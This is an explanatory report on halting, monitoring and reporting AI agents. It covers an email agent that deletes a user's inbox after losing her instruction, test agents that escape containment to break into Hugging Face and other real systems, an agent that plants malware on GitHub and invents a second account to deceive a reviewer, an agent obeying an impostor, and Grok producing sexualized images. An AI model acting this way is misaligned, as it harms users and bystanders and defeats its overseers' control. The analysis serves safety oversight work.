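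A user's message to stop may reach the model late. Some programs hold new messages until the current task ends, and others deliver them only between steps. A single step can be a script that deletes emails one after another. The model is not involved while the script runs, so it cannot stop the deletions even if it would have obeyed the message.

An instruction may also get lost. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so when a conversation grows too long, the program shortens it, often by replacing older messages with a summary. Developers call this compaction. If the summary leaves out an instruction, the model no longer has it.

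Finally, the model may read the message and continue anyway, as some models did in experiments even when researchers had told them to allow a shutdown.

### What happened to Yue's messages

Yue explained that her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, during which the agent lost her original instruction. This would also explain why the small test inbox had caused no trouble.

It is less clear what happened to her stop messages. The agent issued several new commands while she was typing, so the model was still producing requests. Either the program had not yet passed her messages to the model, or the model received them and continued. A log of the text the program sent to the model at each step would show which happened, but the screenshot shows only the chat.

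The agent's explanation reveals little about what went wrong. It replied "I violated it", apparently meaning Yue's rule about asking first, and promised that it would not happen again. A model generates such a reply from the conversation, where Yue had just described the problem. The promise was also only text in that conversation, so a later compaction could remove it.

Nothing in the exchange suggests that the agent was trying to avoid being switched off. Perez argues that the common failure in realistic settings is drift, in which an agent takes one sensible-looking step after another until it does something it shouldn't. In one study he cites, a simple monitor detected about 95% of such violations, on average nearly four steps before they happened. A monitor like that could have alerted Yue earlier, but she would still have needed a way to stop the agent.

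The remedy depends on the cause. If stop messages arrive late, the program can check for new ones before every action. If the model continues despite them, the program itself has to end the loop when it receives the word "stop", without calling the model. This would solve both problems, provided the program also ends any script already running.

The lost instruction needs a different solution. Yue's rule existed only as text in the conversation. If she had given the program permission to read her email but not delete it, compaction could not have removed the restriction.

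A stop also has to work quickly. In a hypothetical case where an agent deletes 20 emails every 10 seconds and a stop takes three minutes to work, the user loses 360 emails.

### Six places to halt an agent

Perez identifies six places where someone can halt a running agent. The table simplifies his account of who typically controls each one and what a halt there does not stop.

| Place | Who typically controls it | What a halt there leaves running or undone |
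|---|---|---|
| The model's output | Model provider | The program may still carry out requests the model has already made |
| Connections to tools, such as an email account | Operator | The program may try again or find another tool |
| The server that runs the program | Operator or cloud company | Someone can start the program again elsewhere |
| The servers that run the model | Model provider | The program keeps running, and so may actions it has already started |
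| The processors | Chip maker or regulator | Chips already in use keep working, because export controls cover only who can acquire them |
| The power supply | Utility or data center | Effects on other systems remain, and the cut may destroy the logs |

Yue used the third. Her Mac mini was the server, and she was both the agent's user and its operator. She might also have been able to revoke the agent's access to her email in her account settings, which many email services let people do from a phone. But she would have had to think of this and find the right page while the agent was deleting her emails.

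The program and its connections are the best places for a user's stop control, because stopping either one affects only that user's agent. Stopping the model's servers would cut off everyone else who uses them.

Even so, disconnecting an agent can leave its work running. The domain-name company OpusDNS warns customers that disconnecting an agent neither pauses nor cancels a bulk job the agent has already submitted, so the customer has to deal with the job separately. Disconnecting also does not affect the customer's API keys, which are separate credentials for the service. An agent that had one of these keys might still be able to use the service.

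One press of a good stop control would therefore end the loop, cancel pending jobs, revoke the agent's access, save the logs, and keep the agent stopped until the user restarted it. It would cancel the jobs before revoking access, because a program that gives up its access first may no longer be able to cancel them.

Model providers have their own ways to halt an agent. OpenAI overhauled its response system after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. An AI monitor now reads agents' written reasoning and alerts staff to apparent danger. Staff must pause the activity unless they determine within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026).

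Pausing by default is sensible because the agent then stops when there is uncertainty. But 30 minutes is a long time when an agent can empty an inbox in a few minutes. OpenAI says it eventually wants fully automatic shutdowns for severe problems.

### What no stop can undo

None of the six halts reverses what an agent has already done elsewhere. Perez lists sent messages, orders and payments, calendar and database entries, and changed records. The user may be able to cancel an order or correct a record, but the recipient of an email may already have read it.

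Irreversible actions seem to be rare so far. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined nearly a million actions by agents that customers had built on its models, and classified 0.8% of them, about 8,000, as irreversible. Nearly half of the sample was software engineering, where people can often restore an earlier version of their work, so the irreversible share is probably higher for an agent that sends email and buys things. Anthropic used its Claude model to classify the actions and could not inspect the underlying data by hand.

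If nobody can reverse an action, stopping the agent helps only before it acts. This is a good reason to require a person's approval before an agent makes a payment, even if the user can halt the agent at any time.

### Stop controls in consumer agents

Yue could at least reach the computer that ran her agent, but newer consumer agents often run on a company's servers, which users cannot reach.

OpenAI's Dots are agents that keep working between conversations. According to OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot*, users choose what a dot may do on its own and can pause it at any time. *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) also describes custom rules that users can set and a separate check before a dot acts. The pause is a hard stop only if OpenAI's program ends the agent's loop. If the program just passes a message to the agent, users could have the same problem as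 Yue.

On December 2, 2026, OpenAI extended Dots to subscribers on its cheaper Plus plan. Ortiz (2026) reported in *Dots opens up* that Dots can now sign in to websites with stored passwords. Plus subscribers in the US can also make purchases within ChatGPT, but the user must approve them.

Meta's Muse runs on a virtual machine in the company's cloud, where the user can watch the agent's browser. A separate system called Sentinel controls its access to the internet and to connected services. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) reported that when Muse proposes an action, Sentinel allows it, blocks it or asks the user. According to SiliconANGLE, Sentinel checks everything that leaves the virtual machine against authorization policies.

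Users can give Muse read-only access to a service. They can also limit a permission to one task, one transaction or a period of time. Sentinel can therefore enforce a rule like Yue's even if the model loses track of it. An expiring permission also limits the damage Muse can do when nobody is watching.

ChatGPT agent, an earlier OpenAI product, asks for confirmation before high-impact actions and requires the user to watch it work on certain sites. OpenAI says users can pause or delete its scheduled tasks on a separate page, so someone who stops a task in a conversation should also check whether it is scheduled to run again.

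*The 2025 AI Agent Index* covers a broader range of agents, but only those available at the end of 2025, before Dots and Muse existed. Of its 30 agents, 20 had documented ways to pause or stop them. Another four had none, even though they could run autonomously: Alibaba MobileAgent, HubSpot Breeze, IBM watsonx and n8n. On some business platforms, customers could only stop all their agents at once or withdraw the agent from use. A manager might hesitate to take such a step because of one faulty agent.

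Some agents that browse the web, including Perplexity's Comet, gave users no easy way to intervene before a task finished. The index relied on public documents and did not test the controls, so it may omit undocumented stop controls or include some that don't work.

A user also has to notice the failure. Yue could see each command in her chat, but the index found detailed action records in only 10 of the 30 agents. Twelve offered no usage monitoring or only warned users who had reached a usage limit.

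### How often people interrupt an agent

The best evidence on how people use these controls comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Anthropic measured how often users interrupted a turn, which runs from a user's request until the agent stops. Users with about 10 sessions of experience interrupted 5% of turns, and more experienced users interrupted about 9%.

Experienced users also required advance approval less often. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent act without any approvals in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, this had risen to more than 40%.

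Anthropic interprets the two trends as a change of strategy, from approving each step to watching and intervening when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but experienced users may also interrupt more because they have let more mistakes through, or because they attempt harder tasks. The figures do not measure how many failures users missed.

People probably use the stop control in Claude Code mostly to steer the agent rather than to halt it in an emergency. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, the most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. Another 17% came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Some people interrupted because they had enough help to continue alone. People who interrupt an agent every day will also know where the control is when they urgently need it.

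Stopping an agent by hand also requires someone to be present. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, but by early January 2026 about one in a thousand lasted more than 45 minutes, and few people will watch a screen for that long.

On complex tasks, Claude Code paused to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it. Such pauses are useful, but the agent has to recognize that it needs to ask, and Yue's agent had lost its instruction to ask.

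### Why people approve almost everything

The other common safeguard is a permission prompt, which asks the user to approve an action before the agent takes it. Claude Code originally asked before running commands or changing files. Users approved 97% of these prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

A high approval rate does not necessarily mean that users were careless, because most of the commands were probably safe. But users rejected 39% of the whole plans that Claude Code presented. The two rates do not measure the same thing, since people may reject a plan because they prefer another approach, but they suggest that users read plans more carefully than prompts to approve commands.

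To test whether people notice danger, Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no harm. Anthropic also tested the commands on auto mode, a feature in which a classifier (an AI system that sorts actions into safe and risky) reviews commands in the user's place. The table is based on Anthropic's published totals.

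| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

The testers caught 143 dangerous commands, or 13.6%, and auto mode caught 937, or 89%. Of the 116 commands that auto mode missed, the testers caught only 6, or about 5%, which is lower than their overall rate. Using both checks would have raised the share of dangerous commands caught from 89.0% to 89.6%.

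These figures may not apply to people working on their own projects. The testers had no code of their own at risk, which may have made them less careful, though knowing they were being evaluated may have had the opposite effect. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, since it reports that business customers using auto mode complete about 25% more code changes.

Testers rejected about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this approval fatigue, where people stop paying close attention to what they are approving.

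Approval fatigue is a kind of alert overload that leaves no backlog. Waymo's remote staff fell behind during the San Francisco power cut, but a programmer who gets too many prompts can clear each one with a click, so the work continues and nobody notices that the prompts no longer work as a check. Anthropic says that developers may have to make dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day in response to prompts. If one prompt in a thousand were dangerous (an invented figure), someone who answers 100 a day would see a dangerous one about every 10 days, after roughly a thousand harmless ones.

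Many users also switch the prompts off. By June 2026, nearly half of those who used Claude Code from the command line had written rules letting it run certain commands without asking. Most of these rules were so broad that they allowed practically any command. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks turned off altogether.

### Ways to ask less often

The simplest remedy is to ask for approval only for actions that matter. Mistral AI's *Safety and approvals* advises users of its Work agent to approve common read-only functions permanently and to keep approving deletions by hand. Muse takes a similar approach, and Meta's executives told Axios that too many requests can lead people to approve them reflexively.

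Asking Yue about every email would have produced hundreds of prompts for one inbox. A single prompt that gave the number of emails the agent was about to delete and a few examples would have been much easier to judge.

Another remedy is a sandbox, an isolated environment where the agent cannot reach anything important. Anthropic describes its sandbox as safe but laborious to maintain, because users must configure it for each new capability. A sandbox would also do little for a task like Yue's, because an agent that manages someone's email needs access to the real inbox.

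Anthropic's main answer is auto mode, which it made the default for new Claude Code sessions on several plans in August 2026. Auto mode's classifier checks for actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. When it blocks one, the agent usually looks for a safer method or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approvals. The classifier should never approve certain actions, such as sending secrets outside the company.

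Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. A seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so differences in the kinds of work they were doing may explain some of this gap. Apollo Research, a safety company, helped reduce the classifier's miss rate in tests with deliberately malicious actions from 12% to 7%.

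Auto mode moves the check from the user to the operator's software, so it is a form of self-monitoring and has the same weakness. The classifier may classify deleting a thousand emails as destructive, but only the user knows which ones she needs. If compaction has removed her instruction to wait from the conversation the classifier reads, the classifier may have no record of it.

Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Its experiment suggests that these reviews should be few and come early in a session, before the prompts become routine.

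## Outsiders who detect and report misbehaving agents online

Summer Yue knew which agent was deleting her email and where it was running, but outsiders often know neither. When an AI agent breaks into a company's servers or attacks someone in a blog post, the people affected can see the damage, but they may not know who runs the agent, or even that it is an AI.

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. The test measured how well OpenAI's models could exploit security flaws, and the agents were looking for a way to pass it. OpenAI had meant to keep them in an isolated environment, but they reached the internet.

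### How OpenAI learned that its agents were responsible

The two companies' accounts, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) and OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, give most of this sequence:

- **July 9–13:** The agents acted against Hugging Face. The company later recovered about 17,600 of their actions, and Hugging Face estimated that they had spent roughly two and a half days inside its systems.
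- **July 16:** Hugging Face announced that it had detected and stopped an intrusion by an AI agent. It did not know which model was behind the agent, and it had reported the incident to law enforcement.
- **July 17:** OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the intruder had reached any of OpenAI's data.
- **July 19:** A security alert at OpenAI flagged unusual activity on its own systems. Staff saw no connection with Hugging Face.
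- **July 20:** OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that its agents had stored, and got in touch again. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them because the intruder had taken them. The companies realized that they were probably investigating the same incident.
- **July 21:** OpenAI announced that its models were responsible.

In *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, Willison (2026) dates the first contact to July 16 but gives the same order of events.

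Hugging Face's announcement reached OpenAI within about a day, but OpenAI considered itself a possible victim, and nothing in the announcement pointed to it as the source. Hugging Face's investigation found the name of one of OpenAI's servers, but neither company has said when. If Hugging Face already had the name on July 17, one more question in that first conversation might have identified OpenAI three days earlier.

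Hugging Face could stop the intrusion only on its own systems. It fixed the flaws, replaced the stolen credentials and rebuilt the affected machines, but it had no access to the program, the model or the computers that ran the agents. The agents kept running at OpenAI and turned to OpenAI's internal network, where they gained administrator control of a research cluster. OpenAI began stopping the test only after the alert on July 19, six days after the agents' last recorded action against Hugging Face.

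### What it took to detect the intrusion

Few victims could have detected and investigated an attack as Hugging Face did. It already used AI to sort through its security logs, and the software flagged the intrusion by connecting several signals. Staff then had AI agents reconstruct the attack from more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days.

The first models Hugging Face tried refused to help. The analysis required submitting large numbers of real attack commands, and the safety filters on commercial models could not distinguish a victim investigating an attack from an attacker. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, a model it could run on its own computers. A smaller company without the hardware or staff might have had to give up.

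Such filters are useful because the same commands could help a real attacker. Model providers could solve this by vetting security teams before an emergency. OpenAI has such a program but added Hugging Face only after the attack.

Even Hugging Face may have been slow to react. The agents spread through its systems over a weekend, and the company afterwards changed its alerts so that serious ones reach staff within minutes on any day.

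### The warnings OpenAI already had

OpenAI had seen signs of trouble well before Hugging Face did. In late May, one of its teams noticed an agent using an improvised message board where agents that were supposed to work separately left each other notes. The team also saw agents reach the internet without permission.

On June 27, a monitoring tool alerted staff to suspicious activity, which they traced to agents using the message board to move through the network. The staff on call decided the test did not need to stop, as Sabin reported in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (2026). In early July the agents overloaded an internal service and caused an outage. OpenAI's repair of the service also wiped the message board, and OpenAI then resumed the tests. The people leading the repair did not know what the other team had seen in May, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident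 and the road ahead* (2026). By July 8 the agents had built a new message board.

OpenAI's own monitoring detected the agents' behavior several times, but nobody who understood the whole situation decided to stop them. An outside report might have helped more than another internal alert, because a company whose servers are under attack is unlikely to dismiss the activity as part of a test.

Hugging Face's detection mainly saved time. OpenAI's alert on July 19 did not depend on Hugging Face, and the stolen credentials would probably have led OpenAI to the company anyway. But that would have been a week after the agents' last recorded action at Hugging Face, and they might have used that week to go further. OpenAI (2026) said in its first statement that its security team had "discovered this anomalous activity internally". This is true of the activity on OpenAI's own systems, but the team discovered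 it three days after Hugging Face had announced the break-in.

### Break-ins that the victims missed

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to review 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. The review began on July 23, and by the next day Anthropic had found three incidents in which Claude had broken into real organizations' systems, the earliest in April. The prompts stated that Claude was in a simulation with no internet access, but the connection was live because of a misunderstanding with the outside company that built the tests.

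Anthropic contacted the three organizations on July 27. The two it reached had not noticed anything, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In the most serious case, Claude had accessed a database holding several hundred rows of a company's live data.

In another of the three incidents, Claude uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public site from which programmers install Python software. PyPI's security systems removed it automatically after about an hour, but 15 real systems had already installed it. An outsider, PyPI, had caught the package but had no reason to look for an AI agent behind it. Anthropic learned of the incident only from its own review.

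The review also missed a fourth incident, which had happened in January. Anthropic found it in August, while gathering records for the independent evaluator METR, in a set of runs that its first search had left out. Anthropic (2026) then searched about 481 million records and found no others as serious.

Neither Anthropic nor its testing partner knew about the January break-in for about seven months. Even a victim that had noticed an intruder would have had little reason to contact Anthropic.

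### The student who found the malicious code

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, had a similar incident that July. It was running agents on a cybersecurity exercise. The agents had open internet access, and the developers' misuse filters were switched off. One agent, using Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, wrongly concluded that it could complete the exercise by getting into a real programmer's project on the code-sharing site GitHub. It submitted code containing hidden malware.

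Sinan Can Demir, a 24-year-old student at the University of Texas at Dallas, read the code and warned the project's maintainer. The agent altered the code to look harmless and argued with him. It also used a second account to pose as a user of the project who had reviewed the code independently. Demir did not realize he was arguing with an AI, and because two people seemed to disagree with him, he began to doubt his conclusion. He then ran the code in an isolated environment and confirmed that it was malicious, and the maintainer rejected it, according to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026).

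AISI found out separately on the morning of July 28, when its monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff ended all the runs within an hour of the alert. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), the alert came from general security monitoring, and the exercise itself was not monitored as it ran.

Demir almost certainly noticed first. Before AISI ended the runs, the agent altered its code, argued with him and brought in a second account. The whole dispute is unlikely to have taken place in the hour between the alert and the shutdown.

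Demir and AISI also saw different parts of the problem. Demir could see that the code was malicious but did not know who had sent it. The route the traffic took triggered AISI's alert, and staff learned of the deception only when they read the agent's records. If the agent had not used Tor, AISI might have taken much longer to investigate.

### Who noticed first

The table covers the incidents that OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI disclosed. "Operator" here means whoever was running the test.

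| Incident | Who noticed first | How the operator found out |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, July 2026 | Hugging Face, within days | An alert about its own systems, then a conversation with Hugging Face |
| OpenAI's agents using other companies' services, July 2026 | Apparently OpenAI | Its investigation of the Hugging Face incident |
| Claude Mythos 5 on GitHub, July 2026 | Almost certainly Demir, within days | AISI's network monitoring |
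| Claude Mythos 5's malicious package on PyPI | PyPI's automatic checks, within about an hour | Anthropic's review in July |
| Two other break-ins by Claude models | Apparently Anthropic | The same review |
| Break-in by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, January 2026 | Apparently Anthropic, seven months later | Gathering records for METR |

Meta has also said that its models hacked real systems during testing, but Sabin, who mentions this, does not say who noticed.

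These cases are too few to show what share of failures outsiders catch. A break-in that the victim missed appears in the table only if the company running the agent searched its records and disclosed what it found. The list is also still growing. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* includes updates for July, August and September.

The outsiders who did notice were unusually well equipped. Hugging Face has a security team, PyPI scans for malware, and Demir could recognize malicious code when he read it. A small business with a weak password has none of these advantages, and at least two of the organizations that Claude broke into never noticed.

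Still, these outsiders noticed the misbehavior within days or even an hour, while Anthropic's reviews found break-ins that were up to seven months old. But the outsider's discovery did not lead the operator to halt the agent in any of the three cases. Hugging Face told the police and the public, Demir told the maintainer, and PyPI deleted the package. The outsiders lacked a way to notify whoever was running the agent.

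### What one person can report

Scott Shambaugh, the Matplotlib maintainer whom an AI agent apparently attacked in an article in February 2026, had fewer resources than any of them. He had the article as evidence but did not know who owned the agent.

He had several places to turn, each with only part of the power he needed:

- GitHub could suspend the agent's account. It did this to the fake accounts in the AISI case, telling Reuters that they had broken its policies on deceptive behavior and hacking, as Carrier Management reported. An openly published insult is a harder case to judge. A suspension also leaves the agent free to carry on elsewhere.
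- The company hosting the article could take it down, but the agent could publish it again on another site.
- The model's provider could cut the agent off completely. But Shambaugh would have had to know which company that was, and the company would have had to work out which of its customers was running this agent.
- A court could order the owner to stop, if Shambaugh could first find the owner.

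Reporting in public also carries a risk that most alarms do not, because an agent can read a public comment and respond within seconds, under as many names as it can register. Shambaugh's refusal apparently prompted the attack on him, and Demir's public warning prompted two fake accounts to contradict him. Reports about an agent should therefore go through a private channel to a person who can check the evidence, rather than to a project's public discussion page.

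### Wikipedia's rules for bots

Wikipedia dealt with a version of this problem long before AI agents, because its editors have used automated programs, or bots, to make simple changes since its early years. The English-language edition's bot policy sets out clear steps for any editor who sees a bot misbehave.

A bot's operator must normally get approval before running it, and must describe what it will do. The bot edits from its own account, which identifies it as a bot and names the operator. An editor who spots a mistake can write to the operator, who must respond to complaints. Many bots also have a stop control that ordinary editors can use, such as a page the bot checks before each edit. If the operator does not answer or the damage is urgent, an administrator can block the account.

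The stop page is a stop request because it works only if the bot's program checks it. An administrator can impose a hard stop by blocking the bot, which makes Wikipedia's own software reject its edits. The administrator does not need to know where the bot is running or what kind of program it is.

These rules suit AI agents quite well. An agent that edits by itself is effectively a bot, and its operator can seek approval like anyone else. An agent that poses as a human editor evades the approval process, as the fake accounts on GitHub would have done, but administrators can still block it for what it does without first proving that it is an AI.

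Wikipedia can be this open partly because mistakes there are easy to repair. It keeps every earlier version of a page, so an editor can undo a bot's changes, and a bot stopped needlessly can resume later with little harm done. A needless stop could do more harm if an agent were halfway through a payment or a hospital booking.

A block also applies only to Wikipedia. If GitHub had adopted the same rules, Shambaugh could have looked up the agent's operator on its profile and complained. But no administrator can block an agent from every site, so an agent that loses its account on one can move to another.

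### Identifiers that travel with the agent

Researchers have proposed giving agents an identity that goes with them from site to site. Alan Chan and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *IDs for AI Systems* that when a system malfunctions, it may be unclear whom to contact to shut it down. Under their proposal, an identifier would belong to a particular instance of an AI system, such as one chat session, and people dealing with that instance could look up information about it. They compared this to aircraft identities, which investigators can use to look up an aircraft's history and others of the same type.

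For Shambaugh, it might have worked like this:

1. The agent's submission to Matplotlib carries an identifier.
2. Shambaugh looks it up and finds the company that provides the agent, with an address for complaints.
3. He sends the company the identifier and a link to the article.
4. The company finds the session, pauses it and contacts the customer.

Someone who reports an agent would not need to learn the customer's name. The company could keep it private, much as a license plate lets the police find a car's owner without revealing the owner's name to passers-by. People may have good reasons to use an agent anonymously, and a public register of owners would expose them to harassment.

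In *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), Chan and other colleagues placed identifiers within a wider set of shared systems that would link an agent's actions to a person or company, let people report incidents, and sometimes reverse what the agent had done. An identifier is of little use without the other systems, because a complaint has to reach someone who can act on it.

Companies have adopted parts of this. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent, for example, adds a cryptographic signature to its requests to websites. OpenAI creates the signature with a secret key, and a website can check it with the matching public key, so it is harder to fake than a name. A site that has verified a request came from ChatGPT agent can block it or complain to OpenAI, but it cannot tell from the signature alone which customer gave the instructions.

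The biggest gap is in agents that people run on their own computers, as Yue did. No company stands between such an agent and the internet to attach an identifier, and an owner who wants to avoid complaints can leave it off. Model providers could attach identifiers to the text their models produce, but the owner's program could remove them before sending the text.

Identifiers would probably not have helped Hugging Face either. The agents had escaped OpenAI's controls and passed some of their traffic through other organizations' services, so any label OpenAI attached at its own gateway might have been lost before the traffic reached Hugging Face. Systems like these work best for agents whose operators want to behave well, and those agents may still account for a large share of everyday mistakes.

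An emergency line would have been simpler and would have suited Hugging Face better. Only a few companies test agents capable of such a break-in. Each could staff a line around the clock and search its own records when a victim sends in a server name or account that the intruder used. On July 16, Hugging Face could have asked each of them whether the agent was theirs. OpenAI had the matching evidence in its systems at the time, and its agents were still running.

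### Stop orders from impostors

If strangers could easily halt an agent, they could also easily do so maliciously. In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), Natalie Shapira and colleagues gave AI agents email accounts, chat access and control of their own files, and had researchers try to make them misbehave. One agent obeyed someone who had copied its owner's display name. It shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrator rights.

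A display name is a bad test of identity because users can usually change theirs at will. Chat services generally give each account a permanent number that nobody else can take. Before acting on a stop order, the program running the agent could compare the sender's number with the owner's, with no noticeable delay for the real owner. This check belongs in the program because the model processes a name as ordinary text, and a stranger may persuade it that they are the owner.

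The agent also made the mistake of treating orders to pause, delete files and hand over administrator rights alike. A false order to pause wastes some time, but deleting files may destroy work permanently, and handing over administrator rights gives the stranger control of everything the agent can reach. If the stop control had only paused the agent and preserved its files, the impersonation would have done little more than waste time. Orders to delete or transfer anything should need much stronger proof.

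But pausing some agents is dangerous, even if a pause looks harmless. Hugging Face relied on AI to detect and reconstruct the intrusion. If any stranger could have paused those systems, the intruder's best first move would have been to do so.

Repeated pauses are a problem too. If any account could pause an agent for 10 minutes once a day, six fake accounts could stop it for an hour, and 144 could stop it all day. Requiring several people to agree would not help much, since the agent in the AISI test invented a supportive second reviewer when it needed one.

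A stop order therefore needs authentication, a check that the person giving it is who they claim to be and has the right to give it. An owner can pass this check in a second. A bystander has no password or registered account, so they have to persuade someone with access, such as a Wikipedia administrator or GitHub's staff. These people may take hours to respond, while an agent can publish an article or spread malware in minutes.

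Checking whether a bystander controls the thing under attack is often easier than checking who they are, and can save time. A website's owner can prove control within seconds by placing a particular file on the site, a method already common for issuing security certificates. The owner could then automatically order an agent to leave that site alone. Such an order needs little further scrutiny, because site owners are generally entitled to turn visitors away and a false order could not affect the agent's work elsewhere.

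This would not have helped Shambaugh, who had no control over the site where the article appeared. But he could have shown that he was the person it named. That might be enough to justify a narrower halt, in which the agent publishes nothing more about him until its owner or a staff member has read the complaint. A false complaint would only delay a blog post.

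## Abuse reports about AI-generated sexual images

In the last days of 2025, a chatbot began producing thousands of sexualized images of real people. Unlike Scott Shambaugh, who had a single article to complain about, anyone the chatbot depicted had to ask for the removal of each image separately.

The chatbot was Grok, made by Elon Musk's company xAI and built into his social network, X. In late 2025, X let people use Grok to edit photos posted on the platform (Golunova, 2026, *The Amsterdam District Court issued an immediate ban on Grok-generated sexual deepfakes*). A user could tag Grok's account in a post with a woman's photo and ask it to show her in a bikini, and Grok would post the result publicly. It typically refused to make nude images but complied with requests for revealing clothes, according to *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*. The people in the photos were bystanders because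 they had not asked Grok for anything.

Estimates of the scale vary widely. The researcher Genevieve Oh analyzed 24 hours of posts from Grok's account in early January and found about 6,700 sexually suggestive or "nudifying" images an hour, according to Bloomberg's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026). The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a research group, estimated that Grok made about 3 million sexualized images between December 29 and January 8, including 23,000 that appeared to depict children. The lowest estimate came from the detection company Copyleaks, which put the rate at about one nonconsensual sexual image a minute, or about 1,440 a day, according to the National Center on Sexual Exploitation's *Grok Still Allows Undressing of Women, Despite New Geo-based Restrictions*. The groups probably counted different things.

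### What the people depicted could report

Ashley St. Clair, a political influencer and the mother of one of Musk's children, reported images to X, which first replied that they did not break its rules. X later promised not to let anyone use or alter images of her without her consent, she told the Associated Press in a report carried by the San Mateo Daily Journal. The National Center on Sexual Exploitation, a campaign group, says X removed some of the images.

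St. Clair is now suing xAI. She says that X left images up for as long as seven days after she reported them and then took away her paid subscription, according to Engadget's *The mother of one of Elon Musk's children is suing xAI*. xAI replied only "Legacy Media Lies" when the Associated Press asked about the allegations.

The Independent reported that she also replied to Grok's posts to ask for the images to be removed. According to her lawsuit, Grok promised to stop and then continued (People Daily's *Elon Musk’s baby mama sues over explicit images generated by Grok* (2026)). The promise was only generated text, like the one Summer Yue's agent made after deleting her email, and it did not restrict what Grok would do for the next user. Ars Technica's *Asking Grok to delete fake nudes may force victims to sue* reported that such a request may require the victim to bring any lawsuit in a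 court of xAI's choosing. A bystander who asks the system to stop could thus take on a user's legal obligations.

Ofcom (2026), Britain's online safety regulator, advised people to report harmful posts to the platform. It also directed adults to the Revenge Porn Helpline, under-18s to the Report Remove service, and anyone who saw possible child sexual abuse material to the Internet Watch Foundation. All of these routes deal with particular images.

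St. Clair's statement that removal took seven days is one person's account. heise online's *X fails to intervene* described another image that was still up more than 24 hours after users said they had reported it, and suggested that X's moderators were overloaded.

An earlier experiment suggests that workload was not the only reason for delay. In *Reporting Non-Consensual Intimate Media* (2024), Li Qiwei and colleagues posted 50 AI-generated nude images on X. They reported 25 under X's policy on nonconsensual nudity and 25 as copyright infringement. X removed all the images reported for copyright within 25 hours, and none of those reported for nudity within three weeks. The sample was small and the images showed invented people. Still, X could evidently remove an image in about a day when a report had legal force. A platform that ignores a valid copyright notice can be liable under US law,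 and in 2024 no federal law imposed a similar duty for intimate images.

### What changed Grok

The table compares outside pressure with changes to Grok. It draws on Ofcom's account, BOOM, Futurism, Taylor Wessing (2026) and Jahangir's *Dutch Court Orders X, Grok to Stop AI-generated Sexual Abuse Content* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Outside pressure | Change to Grok |
|---|---|---|
| January 2–9 | India's technology ministry demanded an explanation from X, and Ofcom contacted the company | X limited image editing to paying users |
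| January 12–15 | Ofcom opened a formal investigation | X said it had blocked edits that put real people in revealing clothing, but such images were reportedly still possible in the UK, France and Belgium the next morning |
| January 20 | Investigations continued in several countries | xAI later told a court that stringent safeguards were in place by this date |
| March 9–26 | A Dutch group showed that Grok could still make a sexualized video of a real person | A court ordered xAI to stop |

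St. Clair said she had been reporting images since 2025, with no visible change to the system. X's first restriction came a week after India's notice. The second came two days after Ofcom opened its investigation and Malaysia's nationwide restriction on Grok took effect, both reported in Daily Sabah's *UK's Ofcom probes X over Grok's sexualized AI images* (2026). Press coverage grew over the same two weeks, so its influence is hard to separate from that of governments.

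The Dutch case is the clearest example of outsiders detecting a problem that the companies said they had fixed. On February 4, Offlimits, a center that helps victims of online sexual abuse, wrote to X and xAI to demand that they end the function. The companies replied on March 9 that Grok could no longer produce such content. The same day, Offlimits uploaded one photo of a real person, and Grok produced a sexualized video without checking for consent. The Amsterdam court decided that this cast reasonable doubt on the companies' safeguards.

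On March 26, the court banned Grok from making sexual images of people living in the Netherlands without their explicit consent. It also barred X from offering Grok on its platform while the violations continued. The penalty for violating the order is €100,000 a day, up to €10 million. Offlimits (2026) argues that the ban in effect applies worldwide, because Grok does not check where the person in a photo lives.

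### Removing an image or stopping the function

A content report is a request for a platform to remove one image. Halting the function that makes the images is a separate decision that the person harmed cannot make.

Grok could make images far faster than anyone could report them, but one effective change to the software would have prevented the images. At Oh's rate of 6,700 an hour, Grok would have posted about 320,000 more images during the 48 hours that US law now allows for removing one. If people had reported all 3 million images in the larger estimate, and a moderator needed a minute for each, X would have needed about 570 moderators working eight-hour shifts every day for 11 days.

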